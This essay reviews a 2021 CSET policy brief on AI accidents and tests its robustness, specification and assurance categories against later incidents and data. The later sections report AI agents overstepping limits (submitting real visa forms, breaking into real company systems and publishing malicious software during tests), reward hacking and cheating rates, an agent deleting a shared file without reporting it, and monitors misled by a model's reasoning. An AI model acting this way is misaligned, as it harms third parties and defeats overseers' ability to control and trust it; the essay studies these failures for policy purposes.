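# "AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat": the 2021 CSET brief and its case for policy against AI failures

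## What does the brief argue?

*AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* is a policy brief by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner about the harm that artificial intelligence can do when it fails by accident. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in July 2021. Arnold and Toner wrote it to persuade US federal policymakers to treat accidental failures as an urgent concern alongside deliberate abuse, and to start addressing them before AI had spread through power grids, hospitals and weapons.

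CSET opened in early 2019 to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and their effects on national security. By its own account, it had more than 50 full-time staff in 2021 and more than $100 million in funding through 2025, with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as its main funder. Arnold, a lawyer by training, was a research fellow there. Toner was director of strategy and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, according to Georgetown Tech and Society's profile *Helen Toner*. She has led CSET since September 2025.

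The brief focuses on systems that run on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A developer supplies many examples, such as labeled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of the software, called a model, until its outputs fit them. Engineers can validate a conventional aircraft control system and show that its chance of failure is extremely low, but machine learning comes with no such guarantee, as CSET pointed out in a companion overview of AI safety. A model can work well for months and then fail in a situation that its training data did not cover.

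### Accidents and misuse

Arnold and Toner distinguish AI accidents from misuse, though they don't define an accident in a single sentence. They use the term for harm, or a failure that could cause harm, from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause. Their examples of misuse are an attack by drone swarms and authoritarian governments using algorithms that discriminate by race or ideology. Their examples of accidents include false arrests after facial recognition errors and software that unintentionally discriminated by race or sex. Discrimination can therefore be an accident or misuse, depending only on whether someone intended it.

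One of Arnold and Toner's examples does not fit the distinction neatly. In a fictional war, insurgents paint patterns on school buses so that an American targeting system will mistake the buses for enemy vehicles. The insurgents intend this error, so it is an accident only from the Air Force's side. Arnold and Toner count it as an accident without comment.

Before the word "accident" reached policymakers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that set much of the field's early research agenda, had defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. In such cases, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, had the right objective but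 no practical way to check it often, or trained the system on too little data or bad data. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that route is quicker, or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean.

Arnold and Toner cite that paper and extend its idea to include the people who work with the machine. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give recommendations to human users have relatively limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control things directly. In five of the brief's twelve scenarios, the software only advises, and the harm occurs because a person trusts its output. A ship's captain holds course because no alarm has sounded, and plant operators leave vents open because the screen reads "safe." Amodei and colleagues mostly did not address this possibility in their 2016 paper.

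Amodei and colleagues set aside scenarios of superintelligent machines because they thought these led to imprecise speculation. Arnold and Toner likewise keep to technology that existed in 2021 or soon would. Six months after the brief, in an interview with Corr (2022) in *The Risks of AI*, Toner used a broader framework by the researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe, which divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risk. Structural risk arises from the way AI changes the incentives and competition around it. The brief has no separate category for it, but includes competition between companies or armies as one of five factors that make accidents more likely.

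### The argument step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

1. Machine learning is highly capable at some tasks and also fragile: it lacks common sense, and it fails in ways that its makers do not foresee.
2. Companies, governments and armed forces are moving it into critical systems all the same, because the benefits are large and their rivals are not waiting.
3. The versions they install now may stay in use for decades, so safer successors will not automatically replace them.
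4. Better technology and pressure from consumers will help, but not enough.
5. Governments therefore have to act before AI is pervasive.

The brief gives the most evidence for its claim that machine learning is fragile. Arnold and Toner cite an experiment in which a few small stickers on stop signs made advanced vision systems ignore the signs, along with laboratory cases of software that met its objective in absurd ways. They also point to the AI Incident Database, a public, nonprofit catalogue of AI harms and near misses that launched in November 2020 and draws mainly on press reports. This evidence shows that such systems fail, but not how often per hour of use or per decision, and Arnold and Toner do not give a rate.

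Arnold and Toner base their claim that AI will spread largely on a market forecast that worldwide spending on it would double in four years, to $110 billion in 2024. Total spending is a loose proxy for the use of AI in power plants. They grant that AI had so far been deployed mostly in newsfeeds, advertising and speech recognition, and that a few sensitive sectors might stay "walled off" for some time. Toner also told Corr that current systems were so prone to failure and so opaque that armies were unlikely to hand all battlefield functions to machines any time soon. Buyers who see these weaknesses will adopt AI more slowly. The argument therefore holds only if buyers underrate the weaknesses or fear a competitor more than an accident, and Arnold and Toner expect both. There is good evidence, from experiments and accident studies going back well before 2021, that people tend to trust machines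 too much.

The claim about decades of use rests on a comparison with COBOL, a programming language first deployed in 1960 on which airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still depended when the brief appeared. The endnote, which includes congressional testimony on aging federal computers, shows that organizations keep old software, but the brief only asserts that they will keep old machine learning models. Organizations have good reason to leave a payroll program alone, because it does the same sum in 2020 as in 1970. They have a reason to retrain a machine learning model, because it becomes less accurate as the world changes from what its training data described. If they fail to retrain it, the old model is a worse hazard than old COBOL, so the comparison could either overstate or understate the danger.

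The brief offers the least support for its claim that markets will not correct the problem, although the case for government action depends on it. Arnold and Toner give the claim one sentence and no endnote. The closest thing to evidence is their account, elsewhere in the brief, of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing rushed to develop to compete with Airbus and that crashed twice, killing hundreds of people. They acknowledge that the aircraft used no machine learning. They also say that it was certified under the same time pressure, which makes the case evidence of weak public oversight as much as of weak market discipline. The brief does not mention liability or insurance, the two private mechanisms that an economist would raise first.

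"AI Accidents" argues for acting soon by pointing to the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters, which look preventable in hindsight. It sees no reason to expect AI to go differently unless someone acts. It adds that AI may cause more accidents than space shuttles or reactors did, because it will be everywhere and people will trust it. However, the brief also compares AI with electricity, which spread slowly. Edison patented the light bulb in 1880, but half of American homes did not have power until 1925. If AI spread at that pace, policymakers would have many years to act. How much harm waiting would do depends mostly on whether AI models become as hard to replace as the COBOL systems the brief compares them to. If owners can replace faulty models cheaply, governments can correct many problems afterward.

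Arnold and Toner sort failures into three kinds. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause the system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it operates. Arnold and Toner credit the scheme to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Ortega and Maini had set it out in the first post of the team's research blog, which Vika (2018) announced that September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. DeepMind used the three terms for areas of research, while Arnold and Toner use them for types of failure. Their version is more useful to officials who have to ask questions about a system but will never build one.

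The brief therefore recommends sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding research on AI safety, investing in standards and testing, and working with other countries, possibly including China.

### Twelve invented cases

About a third of the brief's main text consists of twelve short fictional stories, six on robustness and three each on specification and assurance. In each one, a company or public agency uses a plausibly named product, and the story describes how it fails and what happens as a result. A missile defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for an attack and fires, and China retaliates. A chemical maker's controller misreads its sensors after a windstorm, and chlorine drifts toward downtown Cleveland. Ten of the stories have an endnote beginning "Inspired by"; the chlorine release and the second of two blackouts have none.

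The clearest pairing of fact and fiction involves a facial recognition error. In November 2018, a traffic camera system in the Chinese city of Ningbo flagged Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric, for jaywalking after detecting her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. A public screen used to shame jaywalkers briefly displayed her picture. The police admitted the mistake on social media, and Tang (2018) reported it in *AI Mistakes Bus-Side Ad for Famous CEO, Charges Her With Jaywalking*. According to the BBC's *Chinese AI caught out by face in bus ad* (2018), the police deleted the photograph and began teaching the system to tell advertisements from people.

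Arnold and Toner imagine the same error in traffic. Their fictional company, IntelliMotor, programs its driverless taxis to brake whenever they detect a human face near the windshield. Engineers step in front of speeding cars on a test range, the cars stop, and the company sends the update to its whole fleet. Then buses in several American cities start to carry advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and the taxis brake for the singer's printed face, causing thousands of collisions. The engineers had confirmed that the taxis stop for people without testing whether they also brake when no one is there. The scenario is also modeled on a driver's 2020 complaint, cited in the endnote, about a car that kept braking for something it mistook for a person.

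Both stories involve the same mistake. In Ningbo it caused one executive some embarrassment, but in the second story it causes thousands of collisions because the brief adds a machine that acts on its own perception at speed and a single update running in every vehicle at once. Neither addition is far-fetched, and the story shows how an error that is harmless in one setting can be deadly in another.

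Other scenarios differ more from their sources. Drivers did say in December 2017 that navigation apps had sent them toward the California wildfires, and the brief's version changes little except the ending. But the skin-cancer app that misses tumors on dark skin comes from a magazine article that warned of what might happen. The school-bus attack draws on laboratory demonstrations, in one of which software mistook a turtle for a rifle, and the autopilot that resists its pilots is again based on the 737 MAX. One source for the phantom missile launches is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a warning computer reported American missiles and a person kept the alarm from going further. The brief's scenario removes that person. Although Arnold and Toner could fairly reply that automation does the same, the scenario turns a near miss into a war. Their endnote also names the USS *Vincennes*, whose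 crew shot down an Iranian airliner with people in charge throughout.

Scenarios like these can show that an accident is plausible, because the mechanism exists and no law of nature or obvious safeguard rules out the rest. They cannot show how often accidents will happen, which requires comparing the number of failures with the number of uses, or how bad a typical accident will be, since the authors choose the ending. Each story also needs several things to go wrong together. In one, hospital-routing software fails at the turn of the year, and dispatchers notice the odd pattern but do nothing. Every added detail makes such a story more vivid but less probable. Arnold and Toner concede that their exact scenarios may never occur, but they write that "we should expect many like them to unfold in the coming years," a forecast of frequency that the stories do not support.

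### Reception

The scenarios helped the brief reach more readers. OODA Loop's *"AI Accidents" framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021), an August article on a site that covers security and technology risk, called it a "noteworthy contribution" and recommended it to companies as a blueprint for logging their own AI incidents. That was a generous reading, since the brief addresses U.S. policymakers and has one paragraph on incident reports. The electronics magazine *EE Times* drew on the brief twice, once for an article about AI in cars, as CSET's *AI in Automotive* noted.

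*National Defense* magazine covered the brief in September 2021 in Tadjdeh's *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, which opened with the phantom missile launches. Toner told the magazine that the armed forces are a particularly high-risk setting because "the chance of failure is higher" there and weapons raise the stakes. She said that all three kinds of failure could occur in military systems and that robustness was a top concern. That emphasis makes sense because armed forces operate in unfamiliar places against opponents who try to fool their sensors.

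CSET treated the brief as the start of a program. In July 2021 its newsletter, *Worth Knowing*, advertised for a research fellow to study real-world AI incidents and draw policy recommendations from them. In January 2022, Toner told Corr that the first full-time researchers on standards, testing and accidents were starting that winter.

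## How do the three kinds of failure happen?

Arnold and Toner explain failures of robustness and specification with two blackouts at a fictional electric utility called Enercorp. The company uses a program named OptiVolt to decide which of its power plants should run. OptiVolt's machine learning model predicts prices and profits minute by minute from weather forecasts, economic data and reports on the state of the grid. When the predicted profit is high, the program starts up the plants best placed to meet demand. When the predicted profit falls below zero, the program shuts plants down without needing human approval.

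### Two blackouts from one program

The first blackout begins when an engineer debugging a system at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed that OptiVolt reads. The data show a huge oversupply of electricity. The error lasts only a few seconds, but by then OptiVolt has begun shutting down several major plants, and the region loses power. The endnote cites the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii as one inspiration for the scenario.

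A year later, Enercorp is running a new version, OptiVolt2, which detects and discards obviously wrong data. A record heat wave sharply raises electricity prices. OptiVolt2 keeps raising, cutting and shifting production to exploit small price differences, and the company earns huge profits. In the fifth week, dozens of turbines break down and the power fails again. The program's data was correct, but its objective did not include wear on the turbines.

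A formula shows why the repair did not help. Let *p* be the price of electricity, *q* the amount a plant produces and *c* the cost of producing it. The software chooses *q* to maximize *pq* − *c*, but Enercorp wants to maximize *pq* − *c* − *w*, where *w* is the damage that rapid changes in output do to the turbines. The false-data blackout happened because the software had the wrong *p*, while the heat-wave blackout happened with the right *p* because the software's formula left out *w*. A filter on incoming data can correct *p* but cannot add *w* to the formula. Adding *w* would not have prevented the false-data blackout either, because the software would still have shut the plants down in response to a false forecast of losses.

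In mild weather, prices move little, *w* stays small, and both formulas lead to nearly the same orders, so months of good service would not reveal the omission. A stricter filter might even do harm in a heat wave, since record prices can look like errors.

### Unfamiliar and hostile data

Distributional shift is a systematic difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developer built it on. It is harder to notice than the grid operator's false figures, which a filter could in principle catch, because each input may be perfectly accurate. The skin-cancer app in Arnold and Toner's scenarios fails this way. Its developer trained it mainly on data from northern Europe and then ran the field tests on the same kind of data, so the tests had the same gap. If the app found 95% of cancers on light skin but only 60% on dark skin, and one test patient in twenty had dark skin,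 its overall score would be about 93%, and the developer could not see the problem from that figure alone.

An adversarial input is designed to cause an error. A low average error rate gives little protection against it. If a vision system misreads one image in a million, ordinary use will seldom produce that image, but an attacker can search for it and then use it every time. The insurgents in the school-bus scenario can take their time searching because they have stolen a copy of the Air Force's code.

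*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which the abnormal input was a broken web page. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

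This happened in testing, so it is weaker evidence than a failure in a product that customers rely on. But it shows how robustness failures change as systems become more capable. An older program would probably have stopped with an error message when the page did not load. The Claude model caused trouble by finding another way to complete the task.

### Objectives that leave something out

Specification problems arise when no simple rule captures everything people want. Arnold and Toner give the example of social media companies that built their recommendation software to maximize engagement. Conspiracy theories and hate speech are engaging, so the software promoted them, and the companies had to keep patching it. A human employee could have realized that the goal did not justify spreading such material.

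Reward hacking is a related problem, in which a system meets the objective as written while defeating its purpose. In one laboratory case, a boat in a video game earned points by setting itself on fire. Arnold and Toner imagine something similar in a chip factory, where managers tell a program to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The program sends commands that overheat and destroy six machines worth more than $100 million each. The factory then makes no chips, so the packaging line never starts and has no outages.

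Arnold and Toner hoped that testing would catch most failures of this kind before release, though they expected rare ones to get through, but by late 2026 such failures were not rare. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that December. It lists how often each of 20 models cheated, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

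*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test run that closely resembles the heat-wave blackout. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The instruction mentioned space but not the other team, much as OptiVolt2's objective left out the turbines.

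Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% on the same scenarios, which suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce it. Gray Swan's researchers chose the scenarios, so the figures do not measure how often an agent will cheat on real work. Even a rate of 0.8%, though, would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million tasks.

### Why people do not stop the failure

In CSET's companion overview, assurance means that human operators can analyze and understand a system. Arnold and Toner also include control in assurance, and they describe four obstacles to it.

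The first is the number of possible cases. A modern model performs millions or billions of calculations for every action, so engineers cannot test every possibility. Companies instead check a sample of its decisions by hand. Suppose inspectors check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The inspectors can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, inspectors would have to check about 3 million decisions without finding an error.

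The calculation also assumes that future decisions resemble the sample. If inspectors had checked OptiVolt2 only in spring, their results would have given no upper limit on how often it might fail in a heat wave.

Because a model's reasoning is opaque, engineers can't use it to predict how the model will behave in cases they haven't tested. Arnold and Toner warned in 2021 that practical solutions were far off and, in some cases, might never come. Failures can also be hard to recognize after they happen. Researchers who look for reward hacking usually rely on human inspection or another language model's judgment, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants shortcuts in the test tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. This makes the measurement more reliable, but real work doesn't contain these planted shortcuts.

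People also come to trust a system that usually works, and may believe its output over contrary evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias. In the hospital-routing scenario, one of the dispatchers who did nothing explains, "we just figured the AI knew what it was doing." The dispatcher had some reason to think so, since earlier decisions that looked strange had turned out well. But because of that experience, the staff ignored signs that should have alarmed them.

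Sometimes an operator sees the problem but has no time or means to act. Software can make and carry out a decision in microseconds. A badly designed screen may hide the control the operator needs. The system may also resist correction, as the autopilot does in the brief's airliner scenario. Arnold and Toner add that a system might learn to resist during training, without anyone designing it to.

### Five risk factors

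Arnold and Toner also list five conditions that make severe accidents more likely. They base the list on past accidents with AI and other technologies and do not rank the conditions.

Competitive pressure leads organizations to deploy faulty systems or cut short testing and training. The brief's example, the Boeing 737 MAX, used no machine learning, so it is evidence about rushed engineering in general. System complexity lets one faulty component disturb others in ways nobody foresaw, and makes the original error harder to find among thousands of interacting sensors. Speed and untrained or distracted users make assurance even harder. A chat window can make a complex, error-prone tool look simple, and even well-trained people lose concentration when they watch a reliable machine for hours.

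The remaining factor, many instances of one model, affects how much harm a single flaw can do. For example, if each car in a fleet of 10,000 driverless cars fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a day, the fleet averages one failure a day, and a day with six or more comes only about once in five years. If all the cars instead share a flaw that a certain condition triggers on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, the average is still one failure a day, but all 10,000 cars fail on the same day.

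Emergency services can cope with one crash a day, but not with 10,000 at once. The shared flaw is also much harder to discover. In a year's trial, the fleet with independent faults would produce about 365 failures for engineers to study, while the fleet with the shared flaw would have a 96% chance of producing none.

Instances can also fail together because they influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A calculation that treats such agents as independent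 will underestimate the chance that many fail at once.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that shared infrastructure, and not only a shared model, can make failures correlated. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that security incidents at the three companies that summer involved the same testing vendor.

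### Testing the scheme on one event

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a secret piece of text from a target machine. The instructions did not specify which machines the model was allowed to target. They said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

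Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model then got into a real security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then realized its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the run, the model usually continued the attack.

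Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures in its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covered the incidents it then knew about. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favored whatever justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

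Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* on the national security site Lawfare, instead blames faulty testing environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Security experts in Simmons (2026), *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, similarly see a need for stronger operational controls. Anthropic partly agrees and believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

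Two pieces of evidence suggest that the model matters as well as the environment. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models in the same setting, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case. Thallam's remedy is still the surer way to protect a test, but it can't protect customers whose agents need the internet.

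All three of the brief's categories fit these incidents. There was a robustness problem because the open connection contradicted the instructions, and Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no solution within bounds. There was also a specification problem because the instructions asked for the secret text and set no limits on where to look. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

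There was also an assurance failure. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so speed did not prevent detection, yet the company did not discover the January incident until August. It eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs that had gone wrong. A random sample of 3,000 would have had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of including any of them. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's description of the environment as simulated. The tests had deliberately left out other safeguards that would have blocked the incident.

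The categories identify separate causes for the two blackouts, since correct data would have prevented one and a better objective the other. In the Claude incidents, isolation, clearer limits or a working monitor could each have prevented at least some of the harm, so the categories describe three aspects of the same failure. Assurance differs from the other two because it explains why a failure continued, not why it began. The categories also overlap in the brief's own scenarios. Arnold and Toner put the tanker accident under assurance, although it starts when a vision system misses debris in fog, and the chlorine release under robustness, although it also depends on operators who trust a screen.

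The Claude incidents are also hard to explain as failures of specification. Arnold and Toner wrote that a machine learning system "can only follow the rules it is given," and an engineer could find the term missing from OptiVolt2's objective and add it. But when Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single cause. The three categories are therefore more useful for questioning a system before using it than for sorting accidents afterward. If analysts assign each accident only one type, their totals will depend partly on which type they consider first.

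## Does the record bear the brief out, and is "accident" the right word?

The best test of the brief so far is *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), also from CSET. Hoffmann studied real cases from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and allowed one incident to count under several causes, so the totals do not depend on which cause an analyst considers first.

### What Hoffmann found

CSET researchers had earlier reviewed more than 200 incidents and traced the "chain of harm" in each, from the use of the system to the injury. They counted an event as AI harm only if the system's behavior led directly to it. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns, or mechanisms, in these chains. But the incidents were not a random sample, and the AIID had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents. The last column below gives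 the nearest idea in the 2021 brief.

| Mechanism | What happens | Nearest idea in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | Misuse |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with it against the developer's intentions | Misuse |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker changes what the system does | Robustness failure |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased output | Robustness or specification failure |
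| Failures of human oversight | People supervising the system miss its errors or do not overrule it | Assurance failure |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it | None |

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, far more than any other mechanism. Given the sample size, the share in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%. Deliberate harm was also common, and in 48 incidents Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. But most incidents had unintentional causes, which supports Arnold and Toner's decision to treat accidents as seriously as abuse.

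One of Hoffmann's rules makes that result more likely. Under it, an incident counted as unintentional when the evidence did not show whether a company had meant to do harm or had neglected to think about it. The rule probably adds little to the 89, because most of the doubtful cases could be either harm by design or integration harm.

The recorded harms look different from those in the brief. Nearly all of Arnold and Toner's twelve stories end in a sudden event, such as a collision or a blackout, while many of Hoffmann's cases involve an office making the same mistake about thousands of people. In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm introduced to set disabled people's home care hours mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a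 lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The record better supports the brief's warning about false arrests. The AIID lists at least eleven incidents in which faulty facial recognition led police to arrest the wrong person.

### When the supervisors fail

Arnold and Toner include human oversight in their third category, assurance, along with opaque models and bad screens. Hoffmann treats human oversight as a separate mechanism, and the cases show why this is needed.

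The testing company ETS ran an exam that immigrants to the United Kingdom could take to prove their English. To catch people who had paid someone else to sit the exam, ETS used voice recognition software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The reviewers declared more than half of these invalid and the rest questionable, and the British government canceled visas and began deportations. A single flagged recording looks plausible, but the total was absurd, and nobody analyzed it.

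Hoffmann attributes this failure largely to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one sees. Neither explains the harm from NarxCare, which gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Many states require them to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can search the data without a warrant. A doctor may distrust a score and still follow it for fear of losing a license. As a result, some patients in severe pain have struggled to get medicine they need. Training doctors to be more skeptical would not help these patients much, because the law would still give doctors a reason to follow the score.

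Explaining a model's output is a popular remedy for overreliance, but in some experiments it has made overreliance worse. People who know more about AI sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. A rule that a human must approve each decision can therefore provide much less control than it appears to.

### Harm without a malfunction

Integration harm has no equivalent in the 2021 scheme. Starbucks, for example, used a program that predicted how many customers each store would have and assigned shifts to match. Employees' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied so much that they could not plan their finances or their lives.

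The Starbucks case resembles the heat-wave blackout at Enercorp, where the software's objective left out wear on the turbines. But Enercorp owned the turbines and paid for the damage, so its software failed by the company's own standard. Starbucks wanted to cut labor costs, and the program did. An engineer who checked the program against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the specification never included the needs of the people the program harmed.

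ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, harmed people in Chicago by using up police time. In the six years after the city's police adopted it in 2016, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the number before. Officers responding to emergency calls set out later, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest. Even a correct alert takes an officer away from another call, so a test of the microphones alone could not have revealed the problem. Hoffmann recommends that organizations assess the likely effects of a system before adopting it and consult the people it will affect.

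### What the counts leave out

By October 2025, the AIID held more than 1,200 incidents, including 279 that its editors had added that year. That is nearly 30 a month, compared with fewer than 20 a month over the previous four years. Arnold and Toner predicted this trend, but it could have several causes.

Suppose people use AI *U* times in a year, a fraction *f* of those uses cause harm, and a fraction *r* of the harmful cases are recorded in the AIID. The number of recorded incidents is then *U* × *f* × *r*. If that number rises by half while use triples and *r* stays the same, *f* has halved, and AI has become safer per use. The AIID provides the number of recorded incidents but not *U*, *f* or *r*.

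The reporting fraction also varies by kind of harm. The AIID depends on journalists, who prefer striking events and subjects already in the news, and Hoffmann expects this to hide integration harm in particular. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of learning among students who rely too much on AI, never appear as incidents. Journalists also can't report what a company hasn't noticed. Anthropic, for example, took until August 2026 to find a break-in that one of its models had carried out in January. An AIID entry may cover one injury or many, so the count doesn't measure severity either.

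Total harm still matters even if each use of AI is getting safer, because it is what people actually suffer. Whether it should worry a government depends on how much harm there would have been without AI.

### Compared with what?

Driverless taxis offer the clearest comparison, because at least one company publishes how far its cars travel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study from the taxi company Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's crashes with police data on human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. The driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes at every severity examined, from any reported injury to suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96%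 less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

Waymo has an interest in such findings, but an outside study agrees. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, counting only those serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 over that distance. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not disclose their mileage.

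Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury, according to Quartz (2026). They drove only on urban roads the company had mapped in advance, so the 94% figure does not cover driving elsewhere.

These results complicate the brief's forecast. As self-driving cars that crash one-third as often as human drivers become more common, AI accidents can rise even while total crashes fall. A database of AI harms will record the self-driving collisions that make the news, but not the collisions that human drivers would have had in their place.

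Averages can also hide a repeated fault. In October 2023, a taxi from Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her while trying to pull over. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, hooked it and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) reports that robotaxis have continued to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. The brief warned of this danger when it listed many copies of one model as a risk factor. But a company can also correct such a fault in every car at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

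Few other uses of AI have comparable data. Nobody publishes how many correct decisions Arkansas's care algorithm made, or how many mistakes the nurses it replaced would have made. For most of the systems in the brief's stories, the record shows that they can fail, but not whether they fail more often than people do.

### Are more capable systems more dangerous?

Hoffmann concludes that harm has so far been only weakly related to capability. Scheduling programs and care algorithms are simple, single-purpose tools, yet they have hurt many people. Rules that apply only to models trained with large amounts of computing power would not cover them. Hoffmann thinks the way people design, test and use a system is a better guide to how dangerous it is.

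More capable systems can do worse things when they fail. The evidence for this consists of examples, with no statistical comparison of harm rates at different levels of capability. It also predates the incidents of 2026, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. A scheduling program cannot publish malicious software or get into a security company's database, however badly it is designed.

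That does not make them more likely to fail. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did. Capability limits how bad the worst accident can be, while training and supervision strongly affect how often accidents happen. Rules based on computing power therefore offer reasonable protection against the worst cases but do little to prevent the ordinary harms common in the AIID.

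### Causes further back in the chain

Even when an event clearly fits the brief's definition of an accident, calling it one may draw attention to the wrong cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that sorting harms into accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step in a causal chain, when the best chance to prevent the harm may come much earlier.

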